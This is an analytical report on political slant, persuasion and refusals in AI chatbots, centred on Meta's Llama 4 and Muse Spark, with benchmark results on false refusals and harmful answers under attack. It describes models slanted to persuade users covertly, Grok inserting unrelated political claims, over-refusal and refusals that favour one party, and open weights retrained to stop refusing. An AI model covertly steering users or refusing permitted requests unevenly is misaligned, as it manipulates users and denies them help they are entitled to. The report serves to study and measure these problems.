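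Participants in the hidden-arguments group were also more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slants its model to influence users therefore risks losing some of them.

A default lean could be more influential because, unlike this experiment, it can affect answers on many subjects and is present when users raise politics themselves, which is when a chatbot has its best chance to persuade. But such conversations are uncommon too. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

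A shared political slant can still add up across users because it pushes them all in the same direction, while opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out. As an example with invented numbers, if one voter in ten has a conversation that moves them by 2 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close election but not in most.

### When influence is harmful

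Changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. A voter who learns from a chatbot that a policy would cost twice as much as she thought is better informed, even if she now supports the other party. Influence is easier to call harmful if it relies on falsehoods or if someone hides it from people who would object.

Deliberate persuasion often involves falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A developer that secretly trained a model this way would harm users by almost any definition of the word. A mild, unintended lean is different, and it seems better to treat avoiding it as a separate goal.

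Knowing about AI may also protect people. In the budget and opinion experiments, Fisher and colleagues found somewhat weaker effects among participants who said they knew more about AI than most people, but this was a correlation in a small sample and appeared on only some measures. Orchinik and Rand (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* because they randomly assigned whether people saw a warning. The warning explained in a few sentences that models can be prompted to persuade and may present facts selectively. It cut attitude change by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 Americans.

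The useful part of such a warning seems to be the information about motives. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant benefit from merely telling people that an AI had written a political message.

Suspicion of bias can also make people reject good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The correction was 28% less effective when people first received a message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among those who received no message, 34.4% completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who received the strongest version of the message.

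This suggests that slant could also do harm by giving a model a reputation for favouring one party, which may make it less able to correct the other party's supporters when they are wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to care about perceived slant. But in this experiment the accusation alone was enough, so a politician could do the same damage by calling a fair model biased.

### Whether refusing is also a harm

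If slant can harm people by influencing them, a refusal might also harm them by withholding lawful speech or help. Askell and colleagues note that if failing to act in someone's interest always harms them, helpfulness and harmlessness become the same criterion. They kept the criteria separate because it is easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit.

A single refusal usually does little harm, because a user who cannot get a campaign leaflet from one model can write it themselves or try another model. The harm is greater if many people rely on the model and it regularly helps only one side. The harm may be greatest where the authorities already restrict criticism, as in the countries where the Oversight Board found more refusals.

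Older models refused political questions unevenly. When Potter and colleagues asked 18 of them about Biden's and Trump's policies, the models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of those about Trump's. Refusals can also favor conservatives. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed a political identity before asking a question. Claude refused most users on contested topics but engaged more with conservatives.

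Systematically refusing one political side more often than the other violates the original definition of harmlessness more clearly than a mild lean does, because the definition rules out discrimination. One could object that discrimination normally concerns race or religion rather than party. But the refused users are still denied help that their opponents receive, whereas it is hard to say who loses what from a slightly slanted answer. Not every refusal is harmful, since nobody is entitled to help with threatening a neighbour.

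### Who defines the harm

A serious objection to calling slant a harm is that it gives power to whoever defines slant. Preventing harm is a reason for a model to override its user's wishes. If slant counts as harm, a developer can have its model refuse a lawful request on the grounds that the answer would be slanted, and a government can demand that models stop "harming" the public with views it dislikes. The US government already uses its purchasing rules to promote its own definition of ideological neutrality.

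Chatbot owners have this power too. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Velez and colleagues say the episode illustrated a common worry that companies could alter their chatbots to steer what millions of people believe.

The Grok case also shows the limits of the objection, because an owner can slant a model without calling slant a harm. Avoiding the word would not remove the owner's power to do so. A published definition of slant could restrain that power, because outsiders could test the model against it. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, as Velez and colleagues point out, so independent audits could detect it.

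The objection is much stronger against a vague standard, such as Meta's undefined "strong political lean". If balance is treated as a goal separate from preventing harm, a developer can measure and reduce a model's lean without gaining a new reason to refuse requests. It can also offer an openly progressive or conservative assistant to people who want one, as some of Potter and colleagues' participants did. If all slant were harmful, such a product would be unsafe even for users who chose it knowingly.

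### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation in April 2025, before he became its adviser on political bias. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck complained Meta AI had repeatedly and falsely linked him to the Capitol riot. He sought $5 million in damages, according to Attitude.

Meta and Robby Starbuck settled his lawsuit in August 2025, and Meta did not disclose whether it had paid him. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he would advise Meta's Product Policy team on "hallucinations" and political bias. In a joint statement, he and Meta said that the company had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since they began talking.

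The settlement treated two different problems, a factual error and political slant, as one. The statement about the Capitol was a factual error that could damage an identifiable person's reputation. It would have been just as wrong about a progressive activist, so it counts as a harm whether or not slant does. A single answer is enough to prove such an error, but political slant usually shows up only when someone compares many answers, and every sentence in them may be true.

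The remedies for slant and fabrication also differ. Checking a model's claims against reliable sources would not stop it from selecting facts that favour one side, and it could still invent a crime after its politics were moved towards the centre. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on false claims. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

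Errors can still have a political pattern. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, across countries and models. A model could also invent more accusations against conservatives than against progressives, which would be both inaccurate and slanted. To test for this, Meta could ask its model about several hundred activists from each side, matched for how well known they are, and count the false accusations. Starbuck, a conservative, had reason enough to complain about a false statement about him, but one case can't show such a pattern.

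## Whether refusals can fall without more harmful answers

A model that refuses less may also help with more requests that it should have refused. Meta's documents for Llama 4 suggest that this need not happen. Meta never set out the argument in steps, but it would go roughly like this:

1. The refusals that Meta removed were of benign requests.
2. Llama 4 can tell benign requests from harmful ones.
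3. Where it fails, the deployer's safeguards catch the rest.
4. So Llama 4 is no less harmless than its predecessor, meaning that it does not cause or assist more harm.

Newer models, including Meta's own, show that a developer can reduce false refusals and harmful answers at the same time. It is less clear that Meta did so with Llama 4. In the one independent test of both generations, Llama 4 Maverick was no riskier than Llama 3.3, but both did badly. The safeguards meant to catch the remaining harmful answers are optional.

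### Were the removed refusals mistakes?

In the model card, Meta says it worked on refusals of "benign prompts", but the announcement's figures, 7% for Llama 3.3 and below 2% for Llama 4, cover refusals of every kind. If Meta put the same questions to both models and removed only mistaken refusals, at least 71% of Llama 3.3's refusals must have been mistakes. That is easy to believe if the questions were about taxes and abortion law, but harder if they included requests for propaganda, as Meta's unpublished set may have done.

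Meta also partly decides what counts as benign. Almost everyone would accept a model writing a speech that calls for a closed border, and most people would object if it wrote that a nationality is stupid, but many requests fall between the two. A developer that widens its definition of "benign" can truthfully report that it removed only refusals of benign requests, even if its model now writes things that other people consider harmful.

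### Why the two errors trade off

A simplified picture helps here. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold *t*. Harmless requests have scores that form a bell curve around 0, and harmful requests have scores that form a bell curve around a higher value *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

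false refusals = 1 − Φ(*t*)

harmful answers = Φ(*t* − *d*)

With *d* = 3 and a threshold of 1.48, the model refuses 7% of harmless requests and answers 6.4% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2.05 cuts false refusals to 2%, but the model then answers 17% of harmful requests. To cut false refusals to 2% without answering more harmful requests, the developer has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, increasing *d* to about 3.6.

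Changing a model's threshold for refusing is easy, and a sentence in the system prompt may be enough. It is harder to make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which Meta attempted with Llama 4 by training on borderline and adversarial prompts together. A fall in refusals could come from either change, so a developer needs to publish both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones. For debated political topics, Meta published figures only for refusals.

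### What the benchmarks of false refusal found

The best-known early test of false refusal is XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe. The labels are debatable. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a set of safety tests from Stanford, lists as harmful a prompt from someone who has lost the keys to their truck and asks how to start it anyway, though many people would answer it.

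XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3 70B could properly answer nearly all of its 250 harmless prompts, so they built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. The resulting 80,000 prompts include about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts identifies models that answer everything.

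Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. The refusal rate for hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

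The correlation reflects where companies had set their models' refusal thresholds in 2024, and it need not hold for every model. The tradeoff already varied between models. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for safe as well as helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and around 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused around 20% more of the harmful prompts and only around 10% more of the harmless ones.

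The Llama results put Meta's work on refusals in perspective:

| Model | Refusals of hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% |

By this measure, nearly all of the improvement came before Llama 4. Cui and colleagues say that it came partly at the cost of answering more harmful prompts. (The test may flatter Meta a little, since Llama 3 70B was one of the three models that voted on which prompts were harmless.)

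A model can score low on such a test and still refuse harmless requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to select prompts near a model's own boundary between safe and unsafe. On average, models refused these prompts significantly more often than those in the ordinary OR-Bench pool. Political requests that mention violence, race or fraud probably often lie near that boundary.

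### How Muse Spark reduced both errors

The best evidence from Meta that the trade-off can move concerns a later model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, compares the model with its predecessor and three competitors. Lower is better in every column:

| Model | False refusals, OR-Bench | Harmful answers under attack | FORTRESS risk score | False refusals, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
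| Muse Spark 1.0 | 8.0% | 25.2% | 20.2 | 6.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 12.3 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% | 0.5% | 16.3 | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 4.5% | 18.2 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 51.0% | 29.8 | 2.1% |

Meta tested 202 kinds of disallowed request, using increasingly elaborate attacks to try to get the model to answer each one. Muse Spark 1.0 answered about 51 and Muse Spark 1.1 answered one. Over the same period, false refusals on 1,263 OR-Bench prompts fell by two fifths. Changing only the threshold for refusal cannot reduce both errors, so Meta must have made the model better at recognising harmful requests, at least in the forms it tested. Meta credits adversarial training, in which the model learns from such attacks.

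Meta designed the attack test and judged its results, but the FORTRESS figures come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. They also show an improvement, although almost entirely in safety. On Scale AI's test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about the same risk score as Muse Spark 1.1, at 12.96, but refused 21% of harmless prompts, more than three times as many.

The trade-off still exists, though. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the fewest false refusals but gives harmful answers far more often than any other model. Meta counts a reply as a false refusal only if it contains an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that", so a model could score well by evading questions without using such a phrase.

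Cybersecurity shows what added safeguards can cost. The figures above describe the model on its own, without the extra defences that Meta places around its products. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, those defences raised false refusals from 10.1% to 11.7% in chat, and from 4.7% to 9.0% when the model worked as an agent using tools. In other words, they blocked about one in 22 of the harmless agent requests that the model alone would have answered. (Meta's summary table gives the chat figure for the model alone as 5.7%, without explaining the difference.)

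The three competitors refused at most 2.5% of the harmless cybersecurity requests, but they gave harmful answers far more often, at rates of 31.6% to 42.5% on Meta's test of misuse in chat, compared with 2.8% for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta seems to have chosen caution on this subject, and says it is working to reduce false refusals. A defender who needs help analysing malware may still do better with one of the other models.

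These tests show that Meta could reduce both errors by mid-2026. They were run on Muse Spark rather than Llama 4, and none is mainly about politics, so they leave open whether Meta had reduced both errors in April 2025.

### Independent safety tests of Llama 4

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful test here because it covers several generations of Llama and measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. It contains 500 harmful requests written by experts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and its harmful counterpart asks how the thieves would get past modern security. About a quarter of the requests concern political violence and terrorism, and the rest concern crime or weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones.

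For each harmful request, the experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains useful help. Three grader models answer them, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes" from most of the graders. A score of 40 therefore doesn't mean that the model fully complied with 40% of the requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public ranking, gives these results for Meta's models:

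| Model | Risk score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.61 | 6.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.79 | 2.18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.09 | 4.95% |

Maverick scored slightly lower on risk than Llama 3.3, the model Meta used as its baseline, but refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. The margins of error for the two risk scores overlap, so the safety gain may be due to chance. The increase in false refusals, from roughly 11 to 25 on 500 prompts, is probably too large to be due to chance. Meta reported fewer refusals on political topics. Both results can be true, because a model can become more willing to discuss abortion while refusing more harmless questions about explosives.

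This test gives no sign that reducing political refusals led to more dangerous answers about weapons or crime. But Maverick's risk score was almost twice that of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and its rate of false refusals was only about one percentage point lower.

As of late 2026, Maverick ranked 73rd of 96 models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.43 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 15.60. Some of the gap between these two models and Maverick may come from filters, because a request that a company's filter blocks counts as zero risk. Like Maverick, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has public weights, but it scored 18.65, so a model with public weights doesn't have to score as badly as Maverick.

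Stanford's tests use simpler requests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, collected the scores in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). A perfect score is 1:

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
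| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Maverick did very well on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 short, obviously dangerous requests. Its XSTest score was also high, but it combines results on harmless and unsafe prompts. If every lost point came from the harmless prompts, Maverick would have refused about 5% of them, so the score can't confirm a refusal rate as low as 2%. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from very good ones.

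Maverick lost a third of the available points on HarmBench, which covers subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. Stanford's version of the test asks for the harmful thing directly, without the various disguises used in the original version, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page. GPT-5 matched Maverick on XSTest and scored 0.98 on HarmBench, so answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous evidently doesn't require answering harmful ones.

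Maverick scored 0.66 on this test, close to the 0.64 that Kaiyom and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B in 2024. The scores come from different releases of the benchmark, so a gap of 0.02 means little, but they don't suggest a sharp decline from the earlier model. Kaiyom and colleagues also found that nine models scored 26% lower on average when the requests came with automated attacks, and Maverick's score would probably fall under such attacks too.

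AIR-Bench is harder to interpret for political content. It takes its risk categories from company policies and government regulations, including those of mainland China. Some people may consider a refusal that follows one of those rules to be a false refusal, and a model that Meta trained to refuse less could lose points for answering lawful questions. This might explain a small part of why Maverick scored only 0.71, but its lowest score, 0.55, was for risks to computer systems and operations, where this explanation seems weak.

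Only one of the independent ratings deals mainly with political harm. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate*, from early 2026, gives Maverick 89 out of 100 for resisting uses such as propaganda, disinformation and political manipulation, and 67.6 for alignment with human rights standards. The first score is reassuring, but the certificate covers only Maverick, so it can't show whether the model's resistance to these uses rose or fell as Meta reduced refusals.

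### Political requests near the line

Meta's suggested system prompt tells the model not to refuse political prompts and makes no exception for harmful ones. For most political requests, this does no harm. The difficult requests are lawful or nearly lawful, come from people with a real political aim, and could hurt someone outside the conversation.

A user might ask for an essay arguing that the country should stop admitting immigrants from a particular place, and want it to say that people from there are born less intelligent. The policy is a legitimate subject, but the claim about intelligence demeans millions of people, and the argument doesn't need it. The best response is probably a forceful case for the policy that leaves the claim out. But a grader that counts partial compliance as refusal would penalize that response, and a developer who trained a model on the grader's scores would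 teach it to include the claim.

Election falsehoods are harder because users often request the false claim itself. A model that writes a post saying voting machines in a named county deleted 10,000 votes, when they didn't, is inventing evidence. If the user wants an argument that the last election was unfair, the model can write about campaign money, district boundaries or real counting errors. "Write a post saying the election was stolen" falls between these two. A model could argue for an audit without asserting fraud it has no evidence for. Adding a disclaimer to a false post is a weaker solution because the user can delete it before publishing.

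Harassment depends on quantity as well as content. One angry letter to a local election official is ordinary politics, but fifty letters in fifty different voices, all sent to her home address, are a campaign of intimidation, even if each would be acceptable by itself. A model that processes one request at a time can miss this pattern, and so can a benchmark made of single prompts.

In these cases, refusing is even-handed if the model would also refuse the matching request from the other side, much as the models in the Oversight Board's study did with requests to justify or satirise violence. The total number of refusals may still look lopsided. If one party's supporters send more requests for invented fraud reports in a given month, a fair rule will refuse them more often. Paired prompts avoid this problem because they include the same number of equally harmful requests from each side.

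### Meta's internal rules for chatbots

An internal Meta document leaked in August 2025 set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) describes the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which runs to more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it, as did its chief ethicist.

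Most of the public anger concerned a rule that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Two other rules are directly relevant to political content. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics. That exception allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The standards also allowed false content if the chatbot said it was false, such as an article claiming that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection.

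Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it had no comment on the examples about race and the royal family. It declined to provide the updated document.

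According to the document, the standards mark the outer limit of what is acceptable and don't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. A company could also have a reason to permit ugly text, since a teacher might want an example of racist pseudoscience for students to critique. But the exception as reported doesn't require such a purpose.

Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and a company whose own product writes it. This distinction seems right, because Meta is at most a careless host when a user posts a racist paragraph on Facebook, whereas Meta AI writes the paragraph itself on request, perhaps from a single line, and can give the next user another version in seconds.

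The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) links the leaked rules to Meta's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that Meta wrote the exception to achieve political balance. Nor has anyone shown that Meta used these standards to choose Llama 4's borderline prompts. If it did, the model may have learned to answer some "benign" requests that most people would want it to refuse.

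### Developers in the driver seat

In Llama 4's model card, Meta says that it aligns the model for "a standard set of risks" and puts developers "in the driver seat" to tailor safety to their own use by defining policies and adding the safeguards they need. Meta also warns that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation", and it doesn't claim that Llama 4 will refuse every harmful request.

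The main safeguard is Llama Guard, a separate model that checks what users send and what the assistant replies. aiXamine's *LLaMA Guard 4* page describes the version that accompanied Llama 4 as a 12-billion-parameter classifier, which Meta made by cutting down Scout and training the smaller model to label text as safe or unsafe. Deployers can block whatever Llama Guard labels unsafe. Meta's demonstration code includes its safeguards by default, but Llama 4's weights work without them.

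For common uses such as chatbots, Meta ran safety tests on systems that combined a Llama model with the Llama Guard 3 filter. Those tests did not cover models deployed without the filter.

The other safeguard is the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or allow others to use it, to break the law or violate people's rights, such as through violence or terrorism. This gives Meta grounds to act against a company that builds a harassment service on Llama 4, but it does little to stop an anonymous person with a downloaded copy, because Meta cannot see their conversations. Enforcement was unclear even when developers could monitor use. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all published such restrictions in 2023, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

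There is a good case for dividing the work between Meta and deployers this way. A bank, a crisis line and a novelist need different limits, and Meta can't know which of them is using the model. A company that trains software to detect hate speech may need thousands of hateful examples. Limits also depend on local law, since Germany prohibits Nazi propaganda that Americans may legally publish. If Meta built the strictest of these limits into the weights, every deployer would get false refusals that are hard to remove, whereas a deployer that wants more caution can quickly add a filter. The argument is especially strong for politics, because many people would rather not have one California company set the limits of debate for everybody.

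One argument against relying on deployers to install filters is that it leaves some people unprotected. Someone who runs Llama 4 at home to write threats is both the deployer and the user, so he has no reason to install a filter, and the people he threatens have no say in the matter. Small businesses may mean well but lack the money or knowledge to filter properly. Llama Guard 4 is also a sizable addition, with 12 billion parameters compared with the 17 billion that Llama 4 uses for each token.

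High steerability makes the problem worse. Meta trained Llama 4 to follow its system prompt closely, which helps a deployer who wants a polite and balanced assistant. It presumably helps just as much when the deployer wants one that mocks one party's voters or writes only for the other side. Because the weights are open, a deployer can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Meta's work on balance and safety therefore sets only the defaults. A deployer can add a filter for dangerous content, such as Llama Guard, but Llama Guard does not check whether a model gives conservatives and progressives equally good essays.

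Filters can also bring back some of the refusals that Meta worked to remove. A deployer who omits the filters keeps the low refusal rate, along with any harmful answers the model produces.

The deeper weakness is that telling developers to add safeguards only assigns responsibility. To conclude that Llama 4 is no more harmful in use, Meta would need to show that deployers do add safeguards, and that these work on the requests Llama 4 gets wrong. It could have tested the second part by publishing how often Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 give harmful answers and false refusals, with and without Llama Guard. Meta also tells outside developers to add their own controls to Muse Spark 1.1, but they reach that model through Meta's servers. Meta can therefore run safeguards itself, watch for persistent misuse and fix a weakness for everyone at once, none of which it can do for copies of Llama 4 that people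 have already downloaded.
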